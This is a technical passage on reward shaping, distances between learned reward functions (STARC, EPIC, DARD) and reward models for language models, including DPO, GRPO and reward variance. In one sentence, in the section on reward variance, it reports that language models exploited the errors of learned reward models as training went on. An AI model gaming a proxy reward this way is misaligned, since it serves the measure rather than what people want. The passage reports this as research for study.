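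In the worked example, a policy that chooses evenly among the three actions in S has, under the original reward, a value of 10 in L, 6 in D and (9 + 5.4 + 4)/3 = 6.13 in S. The canonical reward for left is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 6.13 = 2.87. It is −0.73 for right, −2.13 for stopping, and 0 for the last steps to the goal and the exit. Under the shaped reward, the policy's values are 5, 5 and 4.13. The canonical reward for left is 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 − 4.13, which is again 2.87, and the other entries also match. The distance is therefore 0, so the two rewards differ only by shaping.

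Now suppose a program learns the original reward except that it puts the exit at 12. Going right then returns 10.8, and the canonical rewards for left, right and stopping are 1.07, 2.87 and −3.93. To compare this list with the first one while ignoring scale, we can use the *cosine* of the angle between them. It is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if one is a negative multiple of the other. We multiply matching entries, add the products, and divide by the sizes of both lists (a size is the square root of the sum of squares):

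(2.87 × 1.07 − 0.73 × 2.87 + 2.13 × 3.93) / (3.65 × 4.98) ≈ 0.51.

After we divide each list by its size, the straight-line distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.51) ≈ 0.99. Halving this gives 0.49, on a scale where 0 means the same policy order and 1 means the opposite. So the reward with 12 at the exit isn't merely shaped.

The table applies the same calculation to other learned rewards.

| Learned reward | Average error per step | Agent's choice | Distance from the original |
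|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | 2.32 | Left | 0 |
| Original, doubled | 4 | Left | 0 |
| Shaped reward with 3 at the goal instead of 5 | 2.72 | Left | 0.09 |
| Original with 9 at the exit | 0.6 | Left | 0.30 |
| Original with 12 at the exit | 1.2 | Right | 0.49 |
| Original with 9.5 for stopping | 1.1 | Stop | 0.66 |

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses the same scale and puts unrelated rewards at about 0.5, but a distance of 0.5 on this scale indicates some agreement. Unrelated rewards would be about 0.71 apart, because two lists at right angles have a straight-line distance of √2 and the scale halves it.

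Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance between two rewards is 0 if and only if they order policies the same way. They also use the distance to bound *regret*, the return under the reference reward that an agent loses by following the learned one. When an agent switches to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly as its current one, it loses at most a constant times the distance times the range of returns under the reference reward, from the worst policy to the best. For some such switch, the loss is also at least a different constant times the distance times that range. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

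For example, if the learned reward is 12 at the exit, it gives a return of 9 both for going left and for a mixed policy that goes right 74% of the time and stops 26% of the time. Switching from going left to the mixed policy lowers the return under the original reward from 9 to 5.03, a loss of 79% of the range from 4 to 9. Switching to always going right loses less, 72%. The guarantee covers any such switch because an agent in training may settle on a policy that isn't optimal under its own reward.

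### EPIC and the dispute over dynamics

Gleave and colleagues had earlier proposed a distance that doesn't use the dynamics, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its canonical form is

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently at random. To see why shaping cancels, let m be the average potential. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. It adds γ(γm − Φ(s′)), −(γm − Φ(s)) and −γ(γm − m) to the averages of the others, and all four additions sum to zero.

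EPIC then samples many steps from a *coverage distribution*, which determines how much each step counts, and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change ρ. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

The five rewards in the worked example aren't enough to compute an EPIC distance. Because EPIC draws S′ independently of the current state, it also needs rewards for impossible steps, such as a jump from D straight to the goal. This is useful if those steps may become possible in deployment. But a learned reward may be arbitrary for steps that never occurred in training, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC can therefore rely on inaccurate values. The paper proposes DARD, a distance that uses the dynamics to choose next states.

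Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC for a different reason, which is that it removes shaping but not redistribution. Two rewards can therefore have a positive EPIC distance even if they rank all policies in a task the same way. For example, a gamble at even odds is worth 5 whether its two outcomes pay 10 and 0 or 0 and 10. The STARC distance between these rewards is 0, but the EPIC distance is positive. Gleave and colleagues could answer that the difference matters once the odds change. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing STARC with the dynamics of the new environment, which works if one knows that environment or can sample from it.

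EPIC's independence from the dynamics can also be a drawback. An earlier section described two rewards that differ only in how they score the two outcomes of one action. One gives 10 for the first outcome and 1 for the second, the other gives 1 and 10, and both give zero for everything else. They rank policies the same way under all dynamics, but their EPIC distance is positive because neither shaping nor scaling turns one into the other.

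The two papers also measure regret differently. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal under the learned reward loses at most

16K × (size of the reference reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where K is at least 1 and grows if the coverage distribution neglects steps that the optimal policies take. At a discount factor of 0.99, the factor 16/(1 − γ) alone is 1,600, so the bound guarantees little unless the distance is tiny. Skalse and colleagues object that the bound covers only optimal policies and depends on the size of the reward instead of the range of returns. Suppose an engineer shapes the original reward with a potential of 1,000 at L. The reward for moving to L rises from 0 to 900 and the reward at the goal falls from 10 to −990, so the size of the whole reward grows about a hundredfold, while the best and worst returns still differ by 5. A loss of 5 would then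 look small next to the size of the reward, although it is the largest loss possible.

### What the experiments found

Gleave and colleagues first compared hand-written rewards on a 3 × 3 grid. Two looked very different, one sparse and one dense, but had an EPIC distance of 0 because they differed only by shaping and scale. Two others had a distance of 0.27 even though they led to the same best route when moves were reliable. If the agent could slip, one of them made it worth taking a small penalty to avoid the risk of a large penalty at a "cliff". Training an agent only on the grid without slipping would not have revealed this difference.

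They then used the maze from Fu and colleagues' experiments, in which a point has to get around a wall. They trained reward models in four ways and added a fifth reward, Mirage, designed to make the distances misleading. Mirage equals the reference reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the reference reward for three sources of coverage, and the average return, measured by the reference reward, of agents trained from scratch on it. Returns closer to zero are better.

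| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert's steps | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
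| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances correctly predicted which of the four learned rewards would produce good agents, even after the wall had moved. Both rewards with small distances led to higher returns in the new maze than the reference reward did. Perfect training on the reference would give the highest possible return as measured by the reference, so returns also depend on how well training went.

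The adversarial results differ from those of Fu and colleagues, whose state-only rewards transferred. Here, the agents the algorithm trained alongside its rewards did well, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but new agents trained on the finished rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest these rewards were reasonable only for steps the original agents took. A researcher who saw only the original agents might have called the rewards wrong but merely shaped.

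Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures of the distance between rewards, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in random tasks with 32 states and 4 actions, to see how closely each tracked the regret of optimal policies. When all three used the same measures of size and distance, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance based on a random policy's values. Using absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC figure to 0.873. The dynamics stayed the same in these tasks, which should favour STARC, so the result doesn't show which distance works better when the dynamics change.

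Skalse and colleagues also tried STARC on a simulated robot arm with continuous states, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. Without halving, the scale runs from 0 to 2. A randomly shaped version of the reference reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reference. They think the estimates were too high because the method adds up absolute values, which makes all the noise positive. They consider this acceptable for ranking rewards, and the ranking was as expected.

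It is a bigger problem for the claim that a reward is merely shaped, because that claim implies a distance of zero. Someone who found a distance of 0.90 without knowing the reward's origin would probably have rejected the claim. A useful control is to shape the reference reward, estimate its distance from the unshaped version, and check whether the learned reward is any further from that version.

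### Making learned rewards readable

Another approach is to examine what a learned reward responds to. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained reward models on images of simple environments. In one environment, a goal appeared in one of two corners, and the reference reward was 1 for reaching it. They used *saliency maps*, which show how strongly each pixel affects a model's output, to guess which features the models relied on, then tested those guesses on hand-made images.

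The model had learned to output 1 when no goal was visible, which worked in training because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it. When Michaud and colleagues removed the goal from an image, the output was close to 1. When they added a second goal, the output stayed close to 0 even though the agent had reached one. But in an environment with two goals, agents trained on the learned reward got almost the same returns as agents trained on the reference reward.

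The model's reward is not merely a shaped version of the reference. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. An agent following the learned reward would go to this object and receive no reference reward. A shaped version of the reference would still produce the right policy, provided the shaping also covered the new states. The learned reward did well in the two-goal environment only because nothing there exposed its mistake.

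Saliency maps can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, because they weight all changes in output equally. In the video game Seaquest, one reward model relied on the on-screen score. Hiding the score made the model's output much noisier, but an agent trained on it still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the reference reward. With the score visible, the two agents scored 712 and 1,746. Michaud and colleagues concluded that researchers needed methods suited to reward functions, but they didn't remove shaping themselves.

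*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) describes a program that searches for the potential that makes a reward easiest to read, either by making most rewards close to zero or by making rewards change little from one step to the next. Jenner and Gleave took a reward of 1 at a goal on a 10 × 10 grid and added several kinds of shaping to it, including random shaping. The program recovered something close to the original reward each time.

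The processing worked less well on rewards that other programs had learned. On the same grid, rewards learned from comparisons stayed noisy after processing, and rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the reference. Jenner and Gleave infer that what these programs learned was "not just a complex but validly shaped version of the ground truth reward". They found similar noise in a task where a car has to climb a hill. When they processed deliberately shaped versions of the reference for that task, the result was in most cases simple and free of noise. So the remaining noise probably came from errors in the learned rewards rather than from a failure to find the right potential.

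The processed reward is still a canonical form, so being easy to read doesn't make it the true reward. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that learning a reward in a more readable form can reduce performance. Its method instead leaves the learned reward unchanged and explains it by comparing trajectories with alternatives.

### Errors that pass for shaping

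Shaping can change behaviour if the potential isn't zero where an episode ends, as the first section showed. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. Entering the first gives a reward of 100 and entering the second gives nothing, but their potentials are 10 and 1,000. The shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

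An earlier proposal, to add no shaping reward on the last step, doesn't avoid this because the agent keeps whatever shaping reward it gained before that step. In the worked example, with a potential of 2 at S and 20 at D, the agent would gain 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 for entering D and never lose it. Grześ shows that the last state's potential has to be zero even when a time limit ends the episode, although the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

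An evaluator can make the corresponding mistake when removing shaping, by allowing nonzero potentials in end states. In the worked example, a program searching for a potential that turns the learned reward into the reference would then always succeed, because with three separate end states it has six potentials to choose and only five rewards to match. It would even accept the reward with 12 at the exit, by giving the exit a potential of −6.67. Subtracting a policy's values avoids this, because no return follows the end of an episode, so end states have a value of zero. This method gives a distance of 0.81 to the reward from the first section, where a potential of 10 in the end state for stopping made the agent stop.

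Constants can cause the same error. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), which proposes a distance for data that cover few of the possible steps, describes EPIC as insensitive to scale, shaping and added constants, and says that all three preserve policies. This is true of tasks that never end, which Gleave and colleagues assume. But lowering all five rewards in the worked example by 6 makes the agent stop, and subtracting values gives a distance of 0.65. Anyone who uses EPIC for episodes should represent the end as a state where the agent stays forever for a reward of 0, so that the lowered reward no longer differs from the original by the same constant everywhere.

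Poor coverage can hide much larger errors. On the expert's steps, the distance between Mirage and the reference reward was 0.00005, about the same as the estimated distance between the reference and itself. On a mixture of expert and random steps, it was 0.397. The expert never went near the misleading spot, but an agent in training might find it.

An even simpler case arises in the worked example if the only data come from an expert who always goes left, so that the evaluator sees just the moves from S to L and from L to the goal. A reward of −10 at the goal then looks like a shaped version of the original, with potentials of 18 at S and 20 at L. Shaping adds 0.9 × 20 − 18 = 0 on the first step and −20 on the second. Along a single route that doesn't branch or return to an earlier state, a suitable potential can turn any reward into any other. To show that a reward is merely shaped, an evaluator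 therefore has to include routes that the expert didn't take.

Most learned rewards also contain some noise, so at best they are approximately shaped. The shaped reward with 3 at the goal instead of 5 is at a distance of 0.09 from the original, and the agent still goes left. With 0.9 at the goal, the distance is 0.40 and the agent goes right. A small distance doesn't guarantee the same best choice, because tiny errors can reverse the ranking of two almost equally good options. The agent then loses little, however. Reporting the distance and the possible loss is more informative than saying that a reward is merely shaped up to noise.

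### When there is no reference reward

People often learn a reward because nobody can write down the right one. Michaud et al. and Jenner and Gleave both note that EPIC is of limited use in these cases, because it can't show whether a learned reward is correct. The same is true of STARC.

Researchers can still compare two learned rewards. Both EPIC and STARC satisfy the *triangle inequality*, so the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances from any third. If two learned rewards are 0.49 apart, as the shaped reward and the reward with 12 at the exit are, then at least one of them is about 0.25 or more from the reference, whatever the reference is. So if the distance is large, at least one reward is wrong, but the distance alone doesn't show which. If the distance is small, either both rewards are nearly right or both are wrong in nearly the same way. Two programs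 trained on the same data can easily share a mistake, so agreement is better evidence if the programs used different kinds of data.

The learned reward can also be tested against new choices. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, that compares a person's preferences with those a reward implies. The paper proves that in tasks that never end, shaping can't change the preferences a reward implies if the options being compared have the same distribution of starting states. If the distributions differ, a person's answers could count against a reward that is merely shaped.

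If a person in S prefers going left to going right, that one answer rules out the reward with 12 at the exit. It leaves the reward with 9 at the exit possible, because that reward also ranks left above right and right above stopping. As an earlier section showed, a choice between going right and a coin toss between left and stopping would reveal its error. Evaluators should therefore include gambles as well as certain outcomes, and choose options on which the plausible rewards disagree.

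A learned reward that passes many such tests is consistent with the person's preferences in the situations tested, but this doesn't justify calling it "wrong but merely shaped". Showing that it is merely shaped requires a reference to compare it with, or enough of the person's preferences to determine the policy order. To call it wrong as well, a researcher needs evidence that distinguishes members of the same class, such as the person's reasons for wanting to reach L. Without such evidence, a researcher who finds that two learned rewards differ only by shaping, with 10 at the goal in one and 5 in the other, has no basis for saying which number is wrong.

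## Reward models for language models

Developers of language models are usually in this position, because nobody can write down a reference reward for a good answer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers fit a *reward model* to these choices. The reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a single number. The developers then train another language model to write answers that get high rewards.

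### An offset for every prompt

The usual assumption about people's choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952. It is the earlier formula for comparing trajectories, with β set to 1 and the rewards of the two answers in place of the returns. The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. With rewards of 3 and 1, people are predicted to pick the first answer 88% of the time, and the same is true with rewards of 103 and 101. Adding any amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt x therefore changes none of the predicted comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

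This offset is a simple case of potential shaping. If we treat a whole answer as one action that ends the episode, adding f(x) is the same as shaping with a potential of −f(x) at the prompt.

The offset doesn't change the best policy either. Developers usually maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the language model they started with, π₀. The penalty is a weight λ times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policy that maximises this quantity is

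π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every numerator by exp(f(x)/λ). It multiplies their sum by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. The scale of the rewards does matter here, because doubling them has the same effect as halving λ.

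### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use this freedom to avoid training a separate reward model. They rearrange the formula for the best policy to give

r(x, y) = λ log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + λ log Z(x).

Z(x) is very hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore replace the reward with the first term, the scaled log-ratio of the two policies, and fit the policy directly to people's choices.

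Rafailov and colleagues prove that if π₀ gives every answer a positive probability, each class of rewards that differ only by prompt offsets has exactly one member of this form. The worked example shows which member it is when we treat S as the prompt and the three routes as answers with rewards of 9, 5.4 and 4, and set λ to 2.

| Starting policy (left, right, stop) | Best policy | Log-ratio rewards |
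|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 80%, 13%, 7% | 1.76, −1.84, −3.24 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 55%, 9%, 36% | 3.41, −0.19, −1.59 |

The margins are 3.6 and 5 in both rows, as in the original. But changing the starting policy nearly doubles the reward for going left, without any change in people's preferences. The log-ratio is therefore a canonical form whose zero depends on the starting policy and λ as well as on people's judgements.

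Calling this log-ratio a reward doesn't rule out the privileged-reward view. Rafailov and colleagues write that they need only "an arbitrary reward function from the optimal class" to find a policy, but they also assume that some hidden reward produced people's choices. Their method shows that training doesn't require the real member of the class, which a supporter of the privileged-reward view can accept.

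The subtitle of their paper calls a language model "secretly a reward model", but any two language models with positive probabilities define a log-ratio, even if nobody trained either on preferences. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show that every language model is optimal for some reward on single *tokens*, the pieces of words it writes one at a time. Being able to represent a model this way doesn't show that it has a reward, just as it doesn't for the program that only lists "left" for S.

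The 2024 paper also widens the class of equivalent rewards from those that differ by a prompt offset to those that differ by potential shaping, where the state is the text written so far and there is no discounting. The log-ratio for a token is then its reward plus the change in the value of the text, where value means the best return still available after the penalty. A text can be written token by token in only one way, so any two token rewards that give every answer the same total differ only by shaping. Comparisons of whole answers therefore can't show how to divide an answer's reward among its tokens. A high log-ratio for a token may mean that people like the token, or only that it tends to lead to a good answer.

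The form developers use still matters when data are limited. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared log-ratio rewards with ordinary reward models that had the same data, loss function and underlying language model. The log-ratio rewards generalised worse, especially to unfamiliar inputs, because they relied more on superficial cues in the tokens. The log-ratio form can express every class, so the two methods learned rewards from different classes rather than rewards that differ only by offsets.

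### What group normalisation cancels

Many developers now train with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The program samples several answers to one prompt and compares each with the group's average, so it doesn't need a separate network to estimate values. In the standard form, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the advantage of answer i is

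(reward of i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group).

For a group that contains each of the three routes once, the advantages are 1.36, −0.35 and −1.01. They are the same for the original returns of 9, 5.4 and 4, the shaped returns of 7, 3.4 and 2, and either set doubled. Subtracting the average removes the offset and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, proves this for any offset and any positive scale, even if they differ from one group to the next. (Programmers often add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the scale cancels almost exactly.)

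GRPO is therefore insensitive to more changes in the rewards than the Bradley–Terry model is. Doubling the rewards of 3 and 1 changes the Bradley–Terry preference from 88% to 98% but doesn't change GRPO's advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that if the group has only two answers, the advantages depend only on which answer has the higher reward.

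Cancelling the offset is harmless because it doesn't affect which policy is best, but cancelling the scale can distort training. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that with a very large group of answers to one prompt, GRPO changes the policy in the same direction as ordinary training but by a different amount. This amount varies between prompts, so some prompts count for more than the designer intended. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that deliberately scales each prompt's rewards. Standard GRPO cancels this scaling, while a version that subtracts the average without dividing preserves it.

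Suppose that all 12 answers in a group are correct, but one uses an unnecessary step and loses a tiny amount of reward. *ViRA* calculates that GRPO gives this answer an advantage of −3.32, however small the penalty. In a group where half the answers are correct, a wrong answer gets only −1. GRPO therefore pushes the policy away from the slightly wasteful correct answer more strongly than from the wrong one. The designer meant the penalty to be small, so its size is not just a matter of notation, even though GRPO ignores it.

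### Where the offset matters

Developers also use reward models for tasks other than ranking answers to one prompt. Suppose one prompt asks for a pancake recipe, another asks for a safe dose of a painkiller, and each has two answers. The table gives the rewards from one model, from the same model with offsets of −4 for the recipe and 2 for the dose, and from a second model trained separately.

| Answer | First model | First model with offsets | Second model |
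|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Recipe B | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Dose C | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Dose D | −1 | 1 | 0 |

With or without the offsets, the first model predicts that people prefer A to B 88% of the time and C to D 95% of the time. Training on either version leads to the same best policy. But the offsets matter if an application shows users only answers with a reward above 0. Without them, it shows A, B and C, but with them it blocks both recipes and shows both doses, including the worse one. A developer who keeps only the answer with the highest reward as a training example would keep A without the offsets and C with them.

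Combining reward models can cause the same problem, depending on the method. Averaging the first and second models puts A ahead of B by 0.5 with or without the offsets, because an offset raises or lowers both recipes equally. A cautious developer might instead use the lower of the two models' rewards, which favours B (1 against 0) without the offsets and A (−1 against −3) with them. For this reason, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the minimum and median meaningless when reward models have different offsets. Averages are still sensitive to scale, so tripling the second model's rewards gives B the higher average.

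Eisenstein and colleagues solve the problem of offsets by training with a small penalty on the square of the sum of each pair's rewards, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. In the example, both versions of the first model would give about 1 and −1 for the recipes and 1.5 and −1.5 for the doses. Developers can then combine several models sensibly, but a threshold of 0 would accept the better answer in each pair even if both answers were dangerous.

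The penalty can't supply information that is missing from the comparisons. A person may think both answers about the dose are unsafe, but choosing one of them doesn't show this. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the ambiguity doesn't arise when people label answers individually, for example as toxic or factually accurate. Comparing answers to different prompts would also help, because it would fix the offsets relative to each other.

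In practice, a reward model can't set each offset separately. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that one network scores all prompts and answers, so the classical theory of what Bradley–Terry data can identify doesn't apply directly. The network's structure and training may produce sensible offsets, but the comparisons give no evidence that they are sensible.

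In Amin and Singh's terms, this is experimental unidentifiability, because different offsets can represent different judgements and the data don't show which is right. Someone who holds the class-only view can use comparisons within a prompt as the test, but then the reward doesn't include whether an answer is good enough. If the test also includes people's verdicts on single answers, the two versions of the first model belong to different classes.

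Reward models can also differ by more than an offset, since an offset can't change which answer to a prompt scores highest. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models that differed only in the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the middle size, for example, accuracy on summaries was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet on two of the three tasks, when two models had different pretraining seeds, they ranked different answers first out of the same 16 more than half the time.

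### Why a correct ranking can train slowly

Developers often evaluate a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be bad for training. They measure how far apart it scores the answers that the language model is likely to write, using the *reward variance*, which is the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean for a given prompt.

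Their first theorem gives a minimum time for training to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to the average variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This holds however accurate the ranking is, and whether one measures progress by the reward model or by the ground truth. When likely answers get nearly equal rewards, changing their probabilities barely changes the expected reward, so training gets only a weak signal. The proof also shows that this signal can't grow quickly during training.

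A second theorem compares two reward models. One ranks all answers correctly but gives the likely ones almost the same reward, so training can take arbitrarily long. The other gives a high reward to one good answer and ranks the rest wrongly. With 100 possible answers, it may rank only 2% of pairs correctly, but training quickly makes the good answer more likely. A third theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the language model, since answers that are likely for one may be very unlikely for another. The theorems assume exact calculations and very small training steps, and the last two also assume that the policy stores a separate number for each answer.

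To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a reward model called ArmoRM as the ground truth. They took about 41,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with pairs of answers, and replaced the original preferences with ArmoRM's. They trained five reward models on 80% of the prompts. The five differed in the share of these prompts, from 0 to 100%, whose answers came from Pythia-2.8B, the language model they were about to train, instead of from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's rewards by 0.001 on half the prompts used to train the language model. They then trained Pythia three times with each of the six reward models and three times with ArmoRM itself.

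| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy, Pythia's answers | Accuracy, UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
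| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken version of ArmoRM raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs (rounds of training), training on a learned reward model raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell, as the language model exploited their errors. Training on accurate reward models also reached a given ground-truth reward with less change to the language model.

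After one epoch, the rise in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a few reward models, including one designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance. With a language model of 1 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.41 for variance alone and 0.89 for the average.

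A second experiment used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train several language models of up to about 3 billion parameters. No reward model was best for every language model. One had the highest variance throughout and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, so these gains didn't carry over to the ground-truth reward.

Members of a shaping class differ only by an offset that moves all the rewards for a prompt together. This doesn't change the variance of those rewards, so none of this shows that the members train at different speeds. Ranking answers in the same order is a much weaker condition. Multiplying a margin of 2 by 0.001 keeps the order but lowers the predicted preference from 88% to 50.05%, and the penalty would then keep the best policy close to the starting one. So the shrunken version of ArmoRM is "perfectly accurate"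 but isn't in the same shaping class as ArmoRM. GRPO would cancel most of the shrinking, but Razin and colleagues used RLOO here, which compares answers to the same prompt without dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards.

The changes that make no difference therefore depend on what developers use the rewards for:

| Use | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to one prompt | Any that keep the ranking for each prompt |
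| GRPO without a penalty | An offset and a positive scale for each prompt |
| Predicting comparisons, or finding the best policy with a penalty | An offset for each prompt |
| Picking the best answer across prompts | Any that keep the ranking of all answers |
| Showing answers above a threshold | Any that keep each answer on the same side |

Offsets may still have affected the experiment indirectly. To put the reward models on a common scale, Razin and colleagues divided each model's rewards by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers, ten for each of 500 prompts. This made the total variance about 1, including differences between the prompts' average rewards. ArmoRM's variance within prompts was 0.256, so roughly three-quarters of its variation was between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average before scaling would have raised its within-prompt variance to about 1 without changing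 any preference. The effect of offsets on the scaling might therefore explain part of the learned models' early lead. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because when the researchers divided by the typical spread within prompts instead, the original variance figures still tracked the speed of training.

### When the ground truth is another model

Razin and colleagues used a reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth because human evaluation is expensive. They cite seven earlier studies that did the same, two of them published in 2025. Their finding that a learned reward beat the ground truth therefore means that ArmoRM's scores rose faster when training used a different reward model, not that people got better answers. The theorems hold for any pair of reward functions, so they don't depend on this choice, and the researchers found similar results with another reward model as the ground truth.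 But if either model can serve as the ground truth, neither is the true reward in the sense the privileged-reward view requires.

Other studies use different substitutes. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Their method achieved a better balance between reward and change to the language model than a standard algorithm with direct access to the program's scores. For summaries, where they had no such program, they used the language model GPT-4 as the judge. In one comparison, its judgements matched people's 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model trained on the same data as the smaller ones. Because the larger model might share the smaller ones' errors, they also used a language model that had not been trained on these data.

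In work on mathematics, the reference is often a rule. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* uses a reward of 1 if an answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. These numbers have a clear meaning even across prompts. But if the designer cares about anything besides a correct final answer, such as whether the reasoning is sound, the rule is not the true reward.

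If the substitute is a model trained on comparisons, its own offsets are arbitrary too. These offsets affect a claim that answers are good because their average reward is above some number, but not a *win rate* (the share of prompts on which a new answer scores higher than an old one) or the rise in average reward on a fixed set of prompts.

### Rewarding progress

Some developers use reward shaping for long answers, adding rewards for individual steps. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance that a separate policy, the *prover*, would complete the answer correctly.

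Suppose the prover's chance of success is 40% at the start and 70% after the first step, and the second step completes a correct answer. Each step then gets a reward of 0.3, for a total of 0.6. If the first step instead lowers the chance to 20% and the second completes a wrong answer, each step gets −0.2, for a total of −0.4. Both totals are lower than the final-answer rewards of 1 and 0 by 0.4, the starting chance of success, so the difference between them is still 1. Progress rewards that replace the final reward in this way are potential shaping, with the prover's chance of success as the potential.

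Every prover then gives a reward in the same class, but some of these rewards are more useful than others. In a simulated task, *Rewarding Progress* found that a prover somewhat stronger than the initial policy led to perfect accuracy after 350 rounds of training. The policy started at a strength of 5, and only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped.

The guarantee for potential shaping holds only if training credits each step with all the rewards that follow it. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes how a step reward that is a negligible part of the return can still dominate training when GRPO standardises the rewards of single steps. If every attempt in a group fails, the final rewards are all equal, and a small step reward may account for almost all the remaining variation. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the small coefficient meant to limit that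 reward's influence. In groups of up to 200 steps, the paper reports advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with a theoretical limit of about 14.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards the steps of mathematical proofs, using Lean, a program that checks whether each step is valid. The paper reports more stable training and better results on two sets of problems than GRPO with rewards for final outcomes alone. It notes that for any proof attempt, the step rewards can be written as differences of a potential, but it does not claim to guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

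That caution is justified, because any step rewards fit this form. Only one route leads to each partial text, so the total reward collected so far can serve as the potential. The guarantee also depends on the earlier condition on end states, which here means that every complete answer to a prompt must have the same potential.
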